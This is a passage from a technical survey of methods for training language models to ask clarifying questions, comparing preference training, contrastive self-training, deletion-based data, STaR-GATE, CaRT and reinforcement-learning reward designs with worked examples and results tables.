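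The models that could choose whether to ask are closer to a real assistant. With double-turn training, Llama 2 asked questions on 56% of queries, up from 12%, and the other two models also asked more. This shows that preference training can encourage questions, but the experiment had no matching model trained on single-reply ratings of questions against direct answers, so it can't show how much of the increase came from considering later turns.

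Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of about 3% in deciding when to ask. Their measure counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the query was unambiguous and the model's answer was correct. Llama 2 scored 61.9% on it, compared with 57.7% when a separately trained model made the decision and 55.4% when the decision was random. The separate model matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous more often than Llama 2 did (59.0% compared with 53.7%), and random decisions matched 52.1%. Matching those labels is an imperfect goal, however, because asking about an ambiguous query doesn't help if the model can't answer it even after the user replies.

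With Llama 2's own questions and answers, the timing it had learned raised F1 by only 0.9 over random timing, from 23.4 to 24.3. Randomly sending 56% of the queries to the version that always asked and the rest to the version that never asked would have given about 27.7. Learning when to ask seems to have lowered the quality of the model's replies by more than better timing raised it.

### Contrasting a question with an answer

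In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) use existing data to determine when an assistant should ask, and simulation to check where the conversation leads. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts with example conversations in which each assistant turn is labelled as a clarifying question or an answer. The turn from the data becomes the preferred reply, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite, so every pair contrasts asking with answering.

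During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers where the data has a question, or the reverse, its reply becomes the rejected one. If both are questions or both are answers, a user simulator continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if that final answer is good and the rejected example if it is bad. DPO then updates the model, and the process repeats with its new replies.

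Suppose the reply to the manager's request in the data is a question. If the model writes plan A instead, training makes plan A less likely. If the model asks about the budget, it is right to ask rather than answer, but the simulated manager's reply doesn't mention Thursday, so the model's plan fails and training makes that question less likely too.

Chen and colleagues applied ACT to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three tasks. The table gives results for PACIFIC, the collection of conversations about financial data, after training on only 50 conversations. The first score averages how well the model did on turns that needed a question and on turns that needed an answer. The second measures its final answers after it had asked a question.

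| Training | Choosing to ask or answer | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated continuations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation improved the model's choice between asking and answering by only 0.8 points, but it improved the model's answers after a question by 7.1 points. The model learned when to ask mostly from the labels and its own replies. The simulation mainly helped it learn to ask questions whose answers it could use.

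Ordinary DPO did worse than SFT. Its preferred replies came from Gemini Ultra and its rejected ones from the smaller Gemini Pro, whether or not either had asked a question. On the second task, a reading comprehension test called Abg-CoQA, ordinary DPO with 250 conversations chose correctly on 88.0% of turns, but its average over the two kinds of turn was only 46.8, about what a model would score if it never asked. ACT's average was higher but still poor, at 53.3. With 100 conversations, SFT was slightly ahead of ACT.

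ACT's advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew. On PACIFIC with 250 conversations, ACT scored 89.6 for choosing correctly, and SFT scored 86.9. In the third task, AmbigSQL, the model writes database queries. Chen and colleagues made its ambiguous requests by altering clear ones. With 250 conversations, every method chose correctly on over 99% of these requests. ACT then produced a working query 52.3% of the time, while SFT on all 14,000 conversations did so 63.1% of the time. A developer with many good conversations may therefore get better results from SFT on all of them than from ACT on a small sample.

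The damage from single-reply ratings may not be lasting. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. When Shaikh and colleagues followed the same recipe, they found that agreement about when to ask got worse. Yet 50 conversations were enough to teach Zephyr to choose fairly well between asking and answering on PACIFIC. Chen and colleagues also used ACT to train the original Mistral model, which hadn't had the earlier training, and it scored 75.7 to Zephyr's 82.2. This comparison can't separate the effects of UltraChat and UltraFeedback, but the earlier training had clearly not made Zephyr hard to teach.

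ACT assumes that the labels correctly mark when a question is needed, which Chen and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their work. If the reply to the manager's request in the data is plan A, ACT will treat a question about Ana as a mistake and never simulate the conversation that would follow. Li and colleagues also rely on ambiguity labels to teach their model when to ask, but they judge each question by how much the user's reply helps the model reach the correct answer.

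## Training on examples that contain the right questions

If a model guesses because the people in its examples guessed, the simplest remedy is to keep training it by imitation but change the examples. Researchers can produce conversations that contain the right questions in several ways. They can delete a fact from a complete request and have the model ask for it. They can let the model try many questions and keep the ones that improved the result. Or they can have a teacher review the model's attempts and mark where it needed help.

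### Deleting a fact from a complete request

Suppose a manager writes, "Ana is away on Thursday. Please divide this project among the team." If a developer deletes the first sentence, they know which question the assistant should now ask and what the answer is, so nobody has to write the question by hand.

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, did this with HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that each depend on several facts from Wikipedia. One problem asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The full context says that Terry Riley recorded the piece and that he was born in 1935, and the researchers deleted the sentence with his date of birth. The model under test reads what is left and asks one question. A second model replies with a sentence from a pool of about 40, which includes the deleted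 one, and a third model then attempts the trivia question with that reply added. The questioner's score is

recovery = 100 × (result with the reply − result without it) / (result with the full context − result without the reply)

A score of 0 means that the question didn't help, and 100 means that it made up for the deletion completely.

| Who asks | All 7,404 problems | 400 problems with human questions |
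|---|---|---|
| A program that repeats the trivia question | 22.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 37.2 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| A human | not tested | 84.4 |

Toles and colleagues state that GPT-4o's questions recover 48% as much of the missing information as a human's questions do, although the scores in their table work out at 55%. The human was one of the paper's authors and knew exactly what the test required. Still, GPT-4o made some plain mistakes. In one problem, the context said that Roger Egeberg had served in the Nixon administration, and the missing fact was when Nixon had been president. GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, which the context had already answered.

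The researchers had Llama 3 try up to 40 times per problem to write a question that brought back the deleted sentence. They then fine-tuned it on 500 of the successful questions. Recovery across all the problems rose from 26.9 to 37.2, a relative gain of 38% (the paper's summary gives 27.6%). Most of the gain remained when the model had only one attempt per problem.

The trained model's questions recovered the deleted sentence in 45% of the 400 problems, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's, but they improved the final answer slightly less often than GPT-4o's did. Any question that recovered the deleted sentence was accepted during training, whether or not the sentence helped. Only about 28% of the problems had any possible reply that would improve the answer. In the rest, the answering model either answered correctly without the deleted sentence or failed even with it.

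In another problem, the trained model correctly asked when the novelist Penelope Lively was born, but then answered its own question incorrectly, giving 1947 instead of 1933. An assistant with this habit would ask whether Ana is free on Thursday and, without waiting for an answer, tell the manager that she is.

Deletion can also produce questions that someone who has read only the shortened request couldn't think to ask. For example, if only the full request mentions a client called Marsh, that reader would not know to ask "When does Marsh need this?" *Asking What Matters*, which applies deletion to software bug reports, filters out questions that mention anything found only in the full report.

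### What these examples leave out

Every problem in Toles and colleagues' test lacks a fact, and there is no penalty for asking, so the model never has to decide whether to ask. A developer could fix part of this by mixing in complete requests with direct answers, so that the model has to check whether a fact is missing. But deleting facts without regard to how likely they were to matter also creates examples in which the question isn't worth asking.

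*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) explains why imitation cannot correct this. In its shopping task, a customer asks about "that jacket" in a shop that has several. The examples come from a program that has data on which jacket the customer means but acts as if it didn't. It asks about price, size or position until only one item fits, and then answers.

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. With two jackets left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one earns 0.9. If the deduction were 1.2, guessing would be better. But the examples would still show the program asking, so a model that copied them would ask too. SFT treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer alike, as mismatches with the demonstrator.

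Difficult cases are also scarce. Of the 11,082 training conversations, 7,405 needed no question and only 162 needed three. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore made 18,600 more by taking real conversations and changing which items the customer might have meant, without inventing any dialogue. They could do this because the shop's records list every item and its attributes.

### Keeping the questions that helped

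A developer who doesn't know the right question can let the model try several and see which one leads to the best result. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) builds a training loop on this idea. It uses 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and 110 invented people with their own histories and tastes. It splits both into training and test groups and pairs requests with people within each group, which gives 25,500 combinations. One round of the loop works as follows.

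1. An oracle, GPT-4, sees both the request and the description of the person, and writes a "gold" response suited to that person.
2. The questioner, Mistral 7B, sees only the request. It asks up to three questions, and a role-player, Mixtral 8x7B, answers as the person would. They hold ten such conversations for each combination.
3. A filter keeps the conversation that makes the gold response most probable, according to the original version of the questioner.
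4. The questioner writes its own final response to that conversation.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the questions and the final response. They leave the role-player's answers out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to speak for the user. The next loop uses the new questioner with a different group of requests and people.

Suppose the questioner gives plan A a probability of 0.7 and plan B a probability of 0.3. If Ana is away, the oracle's gold response is plan B. A conversation about the budget leaves its log probability at −1.2, while asking about Thursday reveals Ana's absence and brings it close to 0. If Ana is free, the gold response is plan A, and its log probability is −0.36 after the conversation about the budget and close to 0 after the question about Thursday. The filter ranks the question about Thursday higher in both cases.

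Like Reflection-DPO, the filter doesn't account for the manager's effort in answering, and it keeps the best of the ten conversations even if it is only slightly better than the others. The researchers also chose the number of questions in each conversation at random, so the model gets no practice in deciding when to stop asking.

After two training loops, GPT-4 rated the trained model's responses above the original model's on 72% of the test tasks. The figure was 65% when Mistral 7B played the user and peaked at 62% with Gemma 7B, so part of the improvement was specific to the role-player used in training.

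Better questions explain only some of the improvement. When the original model wrote responses based on conversations that the trained model had conducted, GPT-4 preferred them in at most 57% of cases, and in 50% after a third training loop. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had never learned to use the answers. If so, much of the trained model's 72% preference rate came from learning to use them.

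Two variations went badly. A model fine-tuned on the questions alone lost the ability to respond and kept asking questions. A model fine-tuned on GPT-4's gold responses did worse than the original model at first and eventually matched it. The gold responses used details that never came up in the conversation. One begins "Given your background as an astrophysicist", and a model that copies such responses learns to invent a background for the user. This is the privileged demonstrator problem again, but here it affects the answer that follows the questions. The full method avoids it because the questioner, which has access only to what the user has said, writes the final response.

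*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) keeps the loop, including fine-tuning on the best of the ten conversations, but then uses DPO to make the best conversation more likely and the worst less likely. It applies DPO separately to the questions and to the final response, giving the response twice the weight. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's responses to those of the untrained one.

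| Training | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| DPO without fine-tuning first | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| TO-GATE | 83.2% | 81.5% |

DPO alone did worst, which suggests that imitating good conversations is a useful start even when it isn't enough. TO-GATE's score with Mistral fell to 77.5% without the separate treatment of questions and to 81.0% without the separate treatment of responses, so the separate treatment of questions contributed more.

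GPT-4 was not a very reliable judge, however. It preferred STaR-GATE's responses 82% of the time when they came first and 66% when they came second. Dou and Liu sensibly averaged the two orders, but the effect of order is larger than the difference between the methods. They also picked the best of four loops for each method, which probably inflates all the figures.

### Marking where the learner should have asked

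STaR-GATE trains only on the best conversations, so its training data contains few examples of how to recover from a bad start. Older work on robots addresses this problem by having a teacher label the situations the learner gets into.

In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to find objects in simulated homes from requests such as "Find a towel in the kitchen". The agent sees only what is in front of it. When it is lost, it can ask an advisor, who replies with directions for the next few steps. During training, one teacher shows the agent where to go and another shows it when to ask. The navigation teacher is a program that computes the shortest path from the full map.

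Recordings of such a program would be poor examples of asking for help, because it never gets lost. Suppose that a learner copies the recordings and takes a wrong turn at 5% of its steps. After ten steps, the chance that it is still on the program's path is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, it is somewhere the recordings never went, and it has no example of what to do there, let alone of asking the way. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the agent make its own way for much of the training, and average the loss over the situations it reaches:

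loss = average, over situations the learner reaches, of its mismatch with what the teachers would do there

The agent chooses its own moves for part of training, but the teacher steers while the agent is following the advisor's directions. If the agent took a wrong turn then, the advisor's directions would conflict with the teacher's shortest path. The researchers accept that this makes training differ from use.

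Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, an account of the same project, reports that an agent that learned when to ask performed about 38% better in unfamiliar homes than one that asked at random, and about 72% better than one that asked at the start. The agent could make only a limited number of requests. Microsoft explains that without a limit, it would learn to ask at every step, since help always raises its chance of success.

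Something similar can happen in a conversation. Suppose the learner asks the manager, "Is there anything else I should know?" and she says no, because she has forgotten about Thursday. If the assistant in the training examples always asks about Ana in its first message, those examples don't show what to do after the manager says no. A teacher who reads the learner's conversation can note that the learner should ask about Ana by name.

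It is difficult to find a teacher that can identify the right questions. In a simulated home, a program with the map can do this without extra effort, but no program has equivalent information about what managers leave out. *AgentAsk* (2025) uses a language model as the teacher. The model reads recorded exchanges between AI agents that work together and marks whether an agent should have asked for clarification, which agent it should have asked, and what the question should have been. It can also mark that no question was needed, which deletion alone cannot do. But the labels cover only recorded runs, so they can't show the trained model what to do after one of its own questions has gone badly.

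### Knowing when to stop asking

An assistant that asks about Ana must also recognise when it has heard enough. One way to teach this is to label each point in successful conversations "continue" or "stop" and fine-tune on the labels. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with simulated medical consultations. In the three conversations it shows in detail, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Length predicted stopping fairly well in the training examples, so the model learned to rely on it.

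Their remedy is to build pairs of conversations in which length doesn't indicate whether to stop or continue. They first measured how often another model reached the right diagnosis at each point, using 50 attempts. Then they selected conversations in which a single question and its answer had raised that rate by at least 50 percentage points. GPT-4o replaced the question with a different one until the rate dropped below 30%. They labeled the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue", and GPT-4o wrote a short reason for each decision.

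For the manager's request, both conversations would contain three questions. In one, the third question is about Ana's Thursday, and the assistant should now write the plan. In the other, the third question is about the plan's format, and the assistant should keep asking only because it still doesn't know about Ana's Thursday.

The researchers tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, could tell the two kinds apart, using 102 conversations. It chose correctly 57% of the time before training, 85% after training on the pairs without written reasons, but only 66% after training with the reasons. Liu and colleagues still favour including reasons. A simple classifier using the models' internal states did better on the version trained with reasons (77% compared with 65%), which they take as a sign that this version had learned something more general. That comparison used about 30 test conversations,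 too few to be conclusive.

CaRT kept a smaller advantage on skin conditions, which came from a separate set of cases. The untrained model and the one trained with ordinary SFT both did worse there than a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions. CaRT is also a form of SFT, so ordinary SFT failed because of its choice of examples. A separate model asks the questions, so CaRT teaches only when to stop.

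### When examples with questions made models worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same tasks and found that imitation did worse than no training. They used writing tasks from 25 professional fields, such as planning maths lessons for a Year 2 class. They gave the model the aim of the task and the background material, but not how an expert would approach it or what the finished document must contain. The model could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who knew both.

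GPT-4o then writes the document in every condition, so the conditions differ only in who asked the questions. Another model checks the document against a list based on the hidden requirements, and the score is the share of listed items that the document satisfies.

| Questioner | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None, prompted to ask | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | SFT on synthetic conversations | 0.47 |
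| GPT-4o | DPO on questions from real meetings | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None, prompted to ask | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT on synthetic conversations | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RL | 0.65 |

The likely cause of the drop is that the language model that wrote the questions already had the answers. Huang and colleagues gave it the whole task, including the hidden parts, and had it write a conversation in which an assistant uncovers them. A shortage of questions can't explain the drop, because the synthetic conversations were full of them.

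Such an author can ask about Ana's Thursday in one conversation and Ben's access to the laboratory in the next, though neither request hints at the need for these questions. A model that learns from these conversations can't tell when to ask which question, so it can copy only the general form of the questions. This fits the researchers' finding that the fine-tuned models, like the untrained ones, tended to ask about information they already had and asked generic questions, such as whether the teacher had any specific learning outcomes in mind.

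The meeting data came from QMSum, a collection of transcripts from academic, industrial and public policy meetings. The people in those meetings presumably asked questions because they didn't know the answers. Training on their questions raised GPT-4o's score even though the meetings were unrelated to the writing tasks. This supports the view that a model can learn from questions if the person asking needed the answer.

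But this version used DPO instead of SFT, so the improvement might come from the method as well as the data. No Qwen model was trained on meetings and no GPT-4o was trained with RL, so the 0.57 and 0.65 come from different models. Only the three Qwen scores compare SFT and RL directly.

The drops after SFT are small and inconsistent across fields. After SFT, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 in social science but fell from 0.50 to 0.36 in technology. Qwen's fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in social science and rose from 0.45 to 0.50 in the humanities. The researchers report a statistically significant difference only between the RL model and the others, so it is safer to conclude that SFT on these conversations failed to help than that it did harm.

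The result is stronger evidence against these examples than against imitation itself. Toles et al. and Andukuri et al. also used SFT, and their models improved. Both teams generated questions with a model that lacked the missing facts, then kept only the questions that had worked. Huang et al. describe no such filter.

Their RL model did well, but the setup favoured it. It earned a reward of 1 for any question that the simulated user would need a hidden sentence to answer. The hidden sentences included the requirements that the final check was based on, and there was no penalty for asking questions. Some of its questions are also strange to ask a user. For the maths lessons, one begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which is what a teacher might ask an adviser. A simulated user with the expert's procedure can answer it, but a teacher who came for a lesson plan may not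 be able to.

Human judges preferred the RL model's work to that of OpenAI's o3-mini in a small comparison. Three annotators looked at 30 pairs. They favoured the RL model's questions in 62% of judgements and o3-mini's in 20%. For outlines, the figures were 50% and 22%. (The paper's headline figures of 42% and 28% are the differences.) The annotators were told to prefer questions that would inspire a brainstorming session over ones that clarified surface details, so a question like "Is Ana free on Thursday?" would have scored badly. They did not judge the models trained with SFT, so it is unknown whether people would also have found those models' questions worse.

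### Imitation as a first stage

Several projects from 2026 use SFT on constructed questions only as a first stage of training. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning interrupted by questions to the user, and explains that this stage teaches the model to ask, but not to judge whether a question is necessary or to ask efficiently. *CLAIM* also starts with synthetic conversations, then continues training, mainly on requests to which a model gives widely differing answers.

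*Asking What Matters* fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 bug reports with details removed, each paired with questions about what was missing. The fine-tuned model often asked about details that the report already contained, and reused generic questions instead of adapting them to the bug. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to try to correct both problems.

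## Training on how the whole conversation turns out

Imitation needs a person, a program or a filter to supply the right question. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score for how the conversation turned out, so a model can learn by trial and error that asking about Ana leads to a higher score. This works only if the model sometimes asks during training and the score rewards questions that help the manager.

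### One round of training

For the manager's request, one round of training works as follows.

1. The developer draws a simulated manager with a hidden fact. Ana is free in 70% of the draws and away in 30%.
2. The model, which sees only the request, either writes a plan or asks a question.
3. If it asks, the user simulator answers from the hidden fact, and the model then writes a plan.
4. A scoring program works out what the plan is worth and subtracts a cost, c, for each question.
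5. The training algorithm makes replies from high-scoring conversations more likely and replies from low-scoring ones less likely.

Researchers call the score of a whole conversation its return:

return = worth of the plan − c × number of questions

Going straight to plan A returns 10 or 0, with an average of 7. Asking first returns 10 − c or 6 − c, with an average of 8.8 − c. Asking therefore has the higher average return as long as c is below 1.8, the value of the question. If Ana were free 98% of the time, c would have to be below 0.12. Nobody has to label the request as incomplete, because the returns already reflect the difference.

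Some developers shrink the reward with each question instead of subtracting a penalty. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) multiply the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is a number between 0 and 1. For the manager's request, asking one question scores higher than answering immediately if γ × 8.8 is more than 7, or γ is above about 0.8. They call a penalty of this kind critical, because each answer from the user makes success more likely and the model could otherwise keep asking forever.

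A single conversation can be misleading about the value of asking. When Ana is free, asking returns c less than plan A, and the benefit of asking appears only in the average over many Thursdays. Some algorithms distort that average. GRPO, which several of the 2026 projects use, has the model attempt the same request several times. It subtracts the mean return of all the attempts from each attempt's return, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the returns are.

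Suppose c is 0.5, all the attempts in a group concern the same Thursday, and half of them ask while the other half choose plan A. If Ana is free, plan A returns 10 and asking returns 9.5. After the division, plan A scores +1 and asking scores −1. If Ana is away, plan A returns 0 and asking returns 5.5, so the scores are −1 and +1. The division hides how much worse a failed plan is than a wasted question. Seven groups in ten push the model away from asking and three push it towards asking, all with equal strength. This is the same 70/30 split against asking that arose when managers compared single replies.

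A developer can avoid the problem by drawing a new Thursday for each attempt or by not dividing by the standard deviation. The problem is also milder if the model chooses plan B in some attempts, since asking scores higher than plan B when Ana is free. But Li and colleagues, like Khebour and Krishnaswamy, keep the hidden fact fixed within a group and divide by the standard deviation, so both teams' models may have faced some of this pressure.

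### Getting the model to ask at all

A model can't be rewarded for asking questions if it never asks any. If it makes five attempts at each request and asks a question in 3% of attempts, 86% of the groups of five contain no question. If it asks in one attempt in a thousand, more than 99% contain none. Penalising attempts that don't ask doesn't help in these groups, because every attempt gets the same penalty and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels it out.

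Many methods therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations that contain questions. The model doesn't have to ask often after this step. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 such conversations before RL. The fine-tuned model never asked a question in 1,952 attempts when they tested it by always choosing the most likely next token. During RL, however, they sampled its replies at random, and some must have contained questions, because the model later learned when to ask.

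The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained had the opposite problem. It is a small model that watches another model work through a customer's request and can step in with a question. It already asked 4.2 questions per task before training, so exploration was easy and RL mostly taught it to ask fewer questions.

Even when a model does ask, RL still has to assign credit to the right part of the conversation. Suppose the assistant asks about Ana's Thursday, then asks which font the manager prefers, and delivers a plan that works. Ordinary GRPO gives every word the assistant wrote the same credit, so both questions become more likely. It takes many conversations to reveal that the question about fonts made no difference.

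### Learning from imagined conversations

*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) makes an early case for training on outcomes. They argue that language models can imitate the flow of a conversation but generally don't pursue a goal through it. If someone prompts a model to act as a travel agent, for example, it writes friendly, realistic replies and soon guesses at an itinerary, without finding out what the traveller enjoys. They think SFT and RL on single replies both encourage this, because when the best reply depends on something the model doesn't know, the best it can do in one reply is guess.

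Their remedy uses a language model to write practice conversations instead of using it as the agent. GPT-3.5 first lists the kinds of people who might talk to the agent. It then writes a full conversation between one of them and the agent, following an instruction about whether the agent should succeed or fail. Finally, it revises the conversation, because the imagined people often revealed their preferences before the agent asked.

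A much smaller model, GPT-2, then learns from this fixed collection by offline RL, which means RL without any new conversations. The method estimates Q, the expected eventual success after writing a particular next token, and V, the expected success from that point in the conversation generally. It then adjusts the model's probabilities:

new probability of token a ∝ old probability of a × exp( β × [Q(a) − V] )

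Tokens that tend to lead to better results than usual become more likely, and β sets how strongly.

Offline RL differs from imitating the conversations that went well. Suppose that 50 assistants go straight to plan A and 50 ask first. All 50 that ask produce a suitable plan, as do 35 of those that guess. A model trained to imitate these 85 successes would ask only 59% of the time, because the other 35 are lucky guesses. Offline RL favours asking because it compares the success rates, which are 100% for asking and 70% for guessing.

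In the synthetic data, though, GPT-3.5 was told whether the agent should succeed before it wrote each conversation. The conversations therefore reflect GPT-3.5's assumptions about what successful agents do, which nobody checked against real outcomes. If guesses usually succeeded in these conversations, offline RL would train the agent to treat guessing as safe.

Hong and colleagues tested their travel agent on 50 simulated travellers, each of whom wanted one of 18 activities. Its first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 prompted to gather information. Within 15 turns, the agent had recommended the right activity 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. But GPT-3.5 often did so by listing many activities, and its turns were nearly three times as long.

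The researchers also trained GPT-2 on the same conversations by imitation, and had 12 people rate how the versions handled difficult moments. In a task about teaching machine-learning concepts, the raters gave the RL version's questions 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for the version that imitated all the conversations and 2.2 for the one that imitated only the successful ones. When a confused learner complained about an explanation, the successful-only version paraphrased it, while the RL version asked what the learner already knew. In the travel task, the ratings for questions barely differed, at 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2. The RL version's clear advantage there was in responding to unhappy customers, for instance by suggesting something cheaper. The researchers had picked moments that the imagined data covered poorly, where they expected RL to do better. They expected the methods to perform about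 equally in ordinary conversations.

### Rewarding a reply for its later effects

Microsoft's *CollabLLM* (2025) replaces the fixed collection with simulation during training. At some point in a conversation, the model writes several possible next turns, such as a statement, a suggestion and a question. From each one, the model and a user simulator continue the conversation several times, with some randomness so that the continuations differ. The reward for a turn is

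reward(turn) = average score of the simulated conversations that follow it

Microsoft scores each conversation on criteria such as whether the user achieved the goal and how efficient and engaging the exchange was. Some scores come from task-specific metrics and others from a language model acting as judge. Microsoft then uses these scores as rewards to train the model with an RL algorithm or DPO.

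Double-turn preferences, described earlier, cover only the user's answer and the reply after it. Longer simulations can credit a question whose benefit appears later, such as one about Ana when the plan also needs a meeting room. But the reward is useful only if the score reflects what the user needs. A judge that scores engagement could reward the assistant for an engaging conversation with a manager who just wants a plan by noon.

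Microsoft reports that CollabLLM did better than a model trained on single replies, including in a study with people. *Reasoning While Asking* compares CollabLLM with other models on three kinds of task where the user's opening request leaves out information. CollabLLM did much better than an untrained conversational model at editing documents (28.0 against 8.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text), but worse on mathematics (16.2% against 21.3% correct) and programming (10.2% against 15.5%). These figures come from a competing project, so they deserve some caution.

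### Paying for good questions directly

A score for the final result gives little information about which question helped, and none if the model didn't ask. Three projects from 2026 add a more direct signal, but they measure the quality of a question in different ways.

*Reasoning While Asking* adds a judge's opinion. The project first has DeepSeek-R1 write out its reasoning on a set of questions, then finds the sentences where the model was least certain of its next words. GPT-4o-mini inserts a question to the user at those points, along with the user's reply. After SFT on the results, the model practises with a simulated user, Llama 3.1 8B. A wrong final answer earns nothing, a correct answer without a question earns S, and a correct answer after n questions earns

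S × (1 + E × H), where E = (N − n) / (N − 1)

H is a judge model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1, and N is the maximum number of turns. When N is 5, E is 1 after one question, 0.75 after two and 0 after five.

This formula never penalises the first question, although *Reasoning While Asking* says the formula rewards a direct answer when the request is clear. If Ana is 98% likely to be free, choosing plan A immediately scores 0.98S on average (counting a plan that works as correct), while asking a question that the judge rates at 0.5 scores 1.5S. The only safeguard against over-asking is that the judge may give a needless question a low rating, and even a question rated zero would score slightly more than the direct answer.

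| Training | Mathematics (% correct) | Programming (% passed) | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model before training | 15.2 | 9.1 | 34.9 |
| SFT, simulated user answers | 9.7 | 9.1 | 24.8 |
| RL, no user to answer | 20.8 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| RL, simulated user answers | 32.7 | 22.9 | 41.4 |

SFT alone made the model worse at mathematics and editing, but RL more than made up for the loss. Compared with the version without a user, having a user to answer the model's questions added about 12 points in mathematics and programming, but only 0.3 in editing. Almost all of the improvement in editing therefore came from something other than new information.

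Most of the improvement over SFT came from rewarding correct answers rather than from the judge's ratings. When the researchers removed the extra reward for questions, the model still got 27.5% of the mathematics problems right.

Deng and colleagues measure information instead of asking a judge. Their reward is the rise in the log probability of the customer's true goal G, once the model has seen the question Q and the answer A:

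reward = (1/L) × [ log P(G | history, Q, A) − log P(G | history) ]

L is the length of the written goal, so long goals don't count for more. Not asking earns exactly zero.

In Ana's case, treat the goal as a single item and ignore L. A yes raises the probability of the truth from 0.7 to 1, which earns 0.36. A no raises it from 0.3 to 1, which earns 1.20. On average the question earns 0.61. If Ana is 98% likely to be free, it still earns 0.10, while silence earns zero. With accurate probabilities, any honest answer to a relevant question has a positive expected reward, so the formula favors asking even when the answer is hardly worth the manager's time. It also ignores the stakes. The researchers find that unnecessary questions are still discouraged in practice, because irrelevant text makes the model's prediction of the goal worse.

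They tested the clarifier on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which an agent uses a company's tools. They trained the clarifier only on retail tasks. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
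| Trained on a judge's rating of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The gains are small, partly because this agent fails most tasks even when it is given the customer's full intentions at the start. In that setting, it completed only 20% of the retail tasks and 16% of the airline tasks. There were only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so a 3-point gain on the airline tasks means one or two more successes per run.

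Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% with no clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one. An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters, more than four times the size, reached 23.0%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the two clarifiers had nearly the same success rate, at 39.7% and 39.6%, but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task and the untrained one asked 2.7, so the customer had about two fewer questions to answer per task.

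Another comparison is harder to interpret. Airline success fell to 10.0% in a version that rewarded only the probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the earlier probability. But training compares several questions from the same point in the same conversation, so the earlier probability is the same for all of them and subtracting it should change nothing. The drop probably reflects chance, unless the versions also scored silence differently.

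Li and colleagues call their method CIGAsk. It rewards a question for how much the user's reply helps the model reach the right answer, and it separately rewards the decision to ask. The score for a conversation is

score = quality of the final answer + 0.3 × gain from each question + bonus

gain = log P(right answer | conversation) − log P(right answer | conversation without the user's reply)

Only the question that produced the gain gets credit for it, so a question about fonts no longer gets part of the credit for a question about Ana. The bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous or clear. On an ambiguous request, it is +0.3 if the model asks a question and −0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it is −0.3 if the model asks and 0 if it doesn't.

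Suppose the model assigns a probability p to a request being ambiguous. With bonuses of these sizes, the expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking. Asking therefore has the higher expected bonus whenever p is above one-third, so a model that follows the bonus will ask about many requests that are probably clear.

The table shows what each signal contributed on the questions about financial tables. Answer quality runs from 0 to 1.

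| Training | Answer quality | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| RL on the final answer | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

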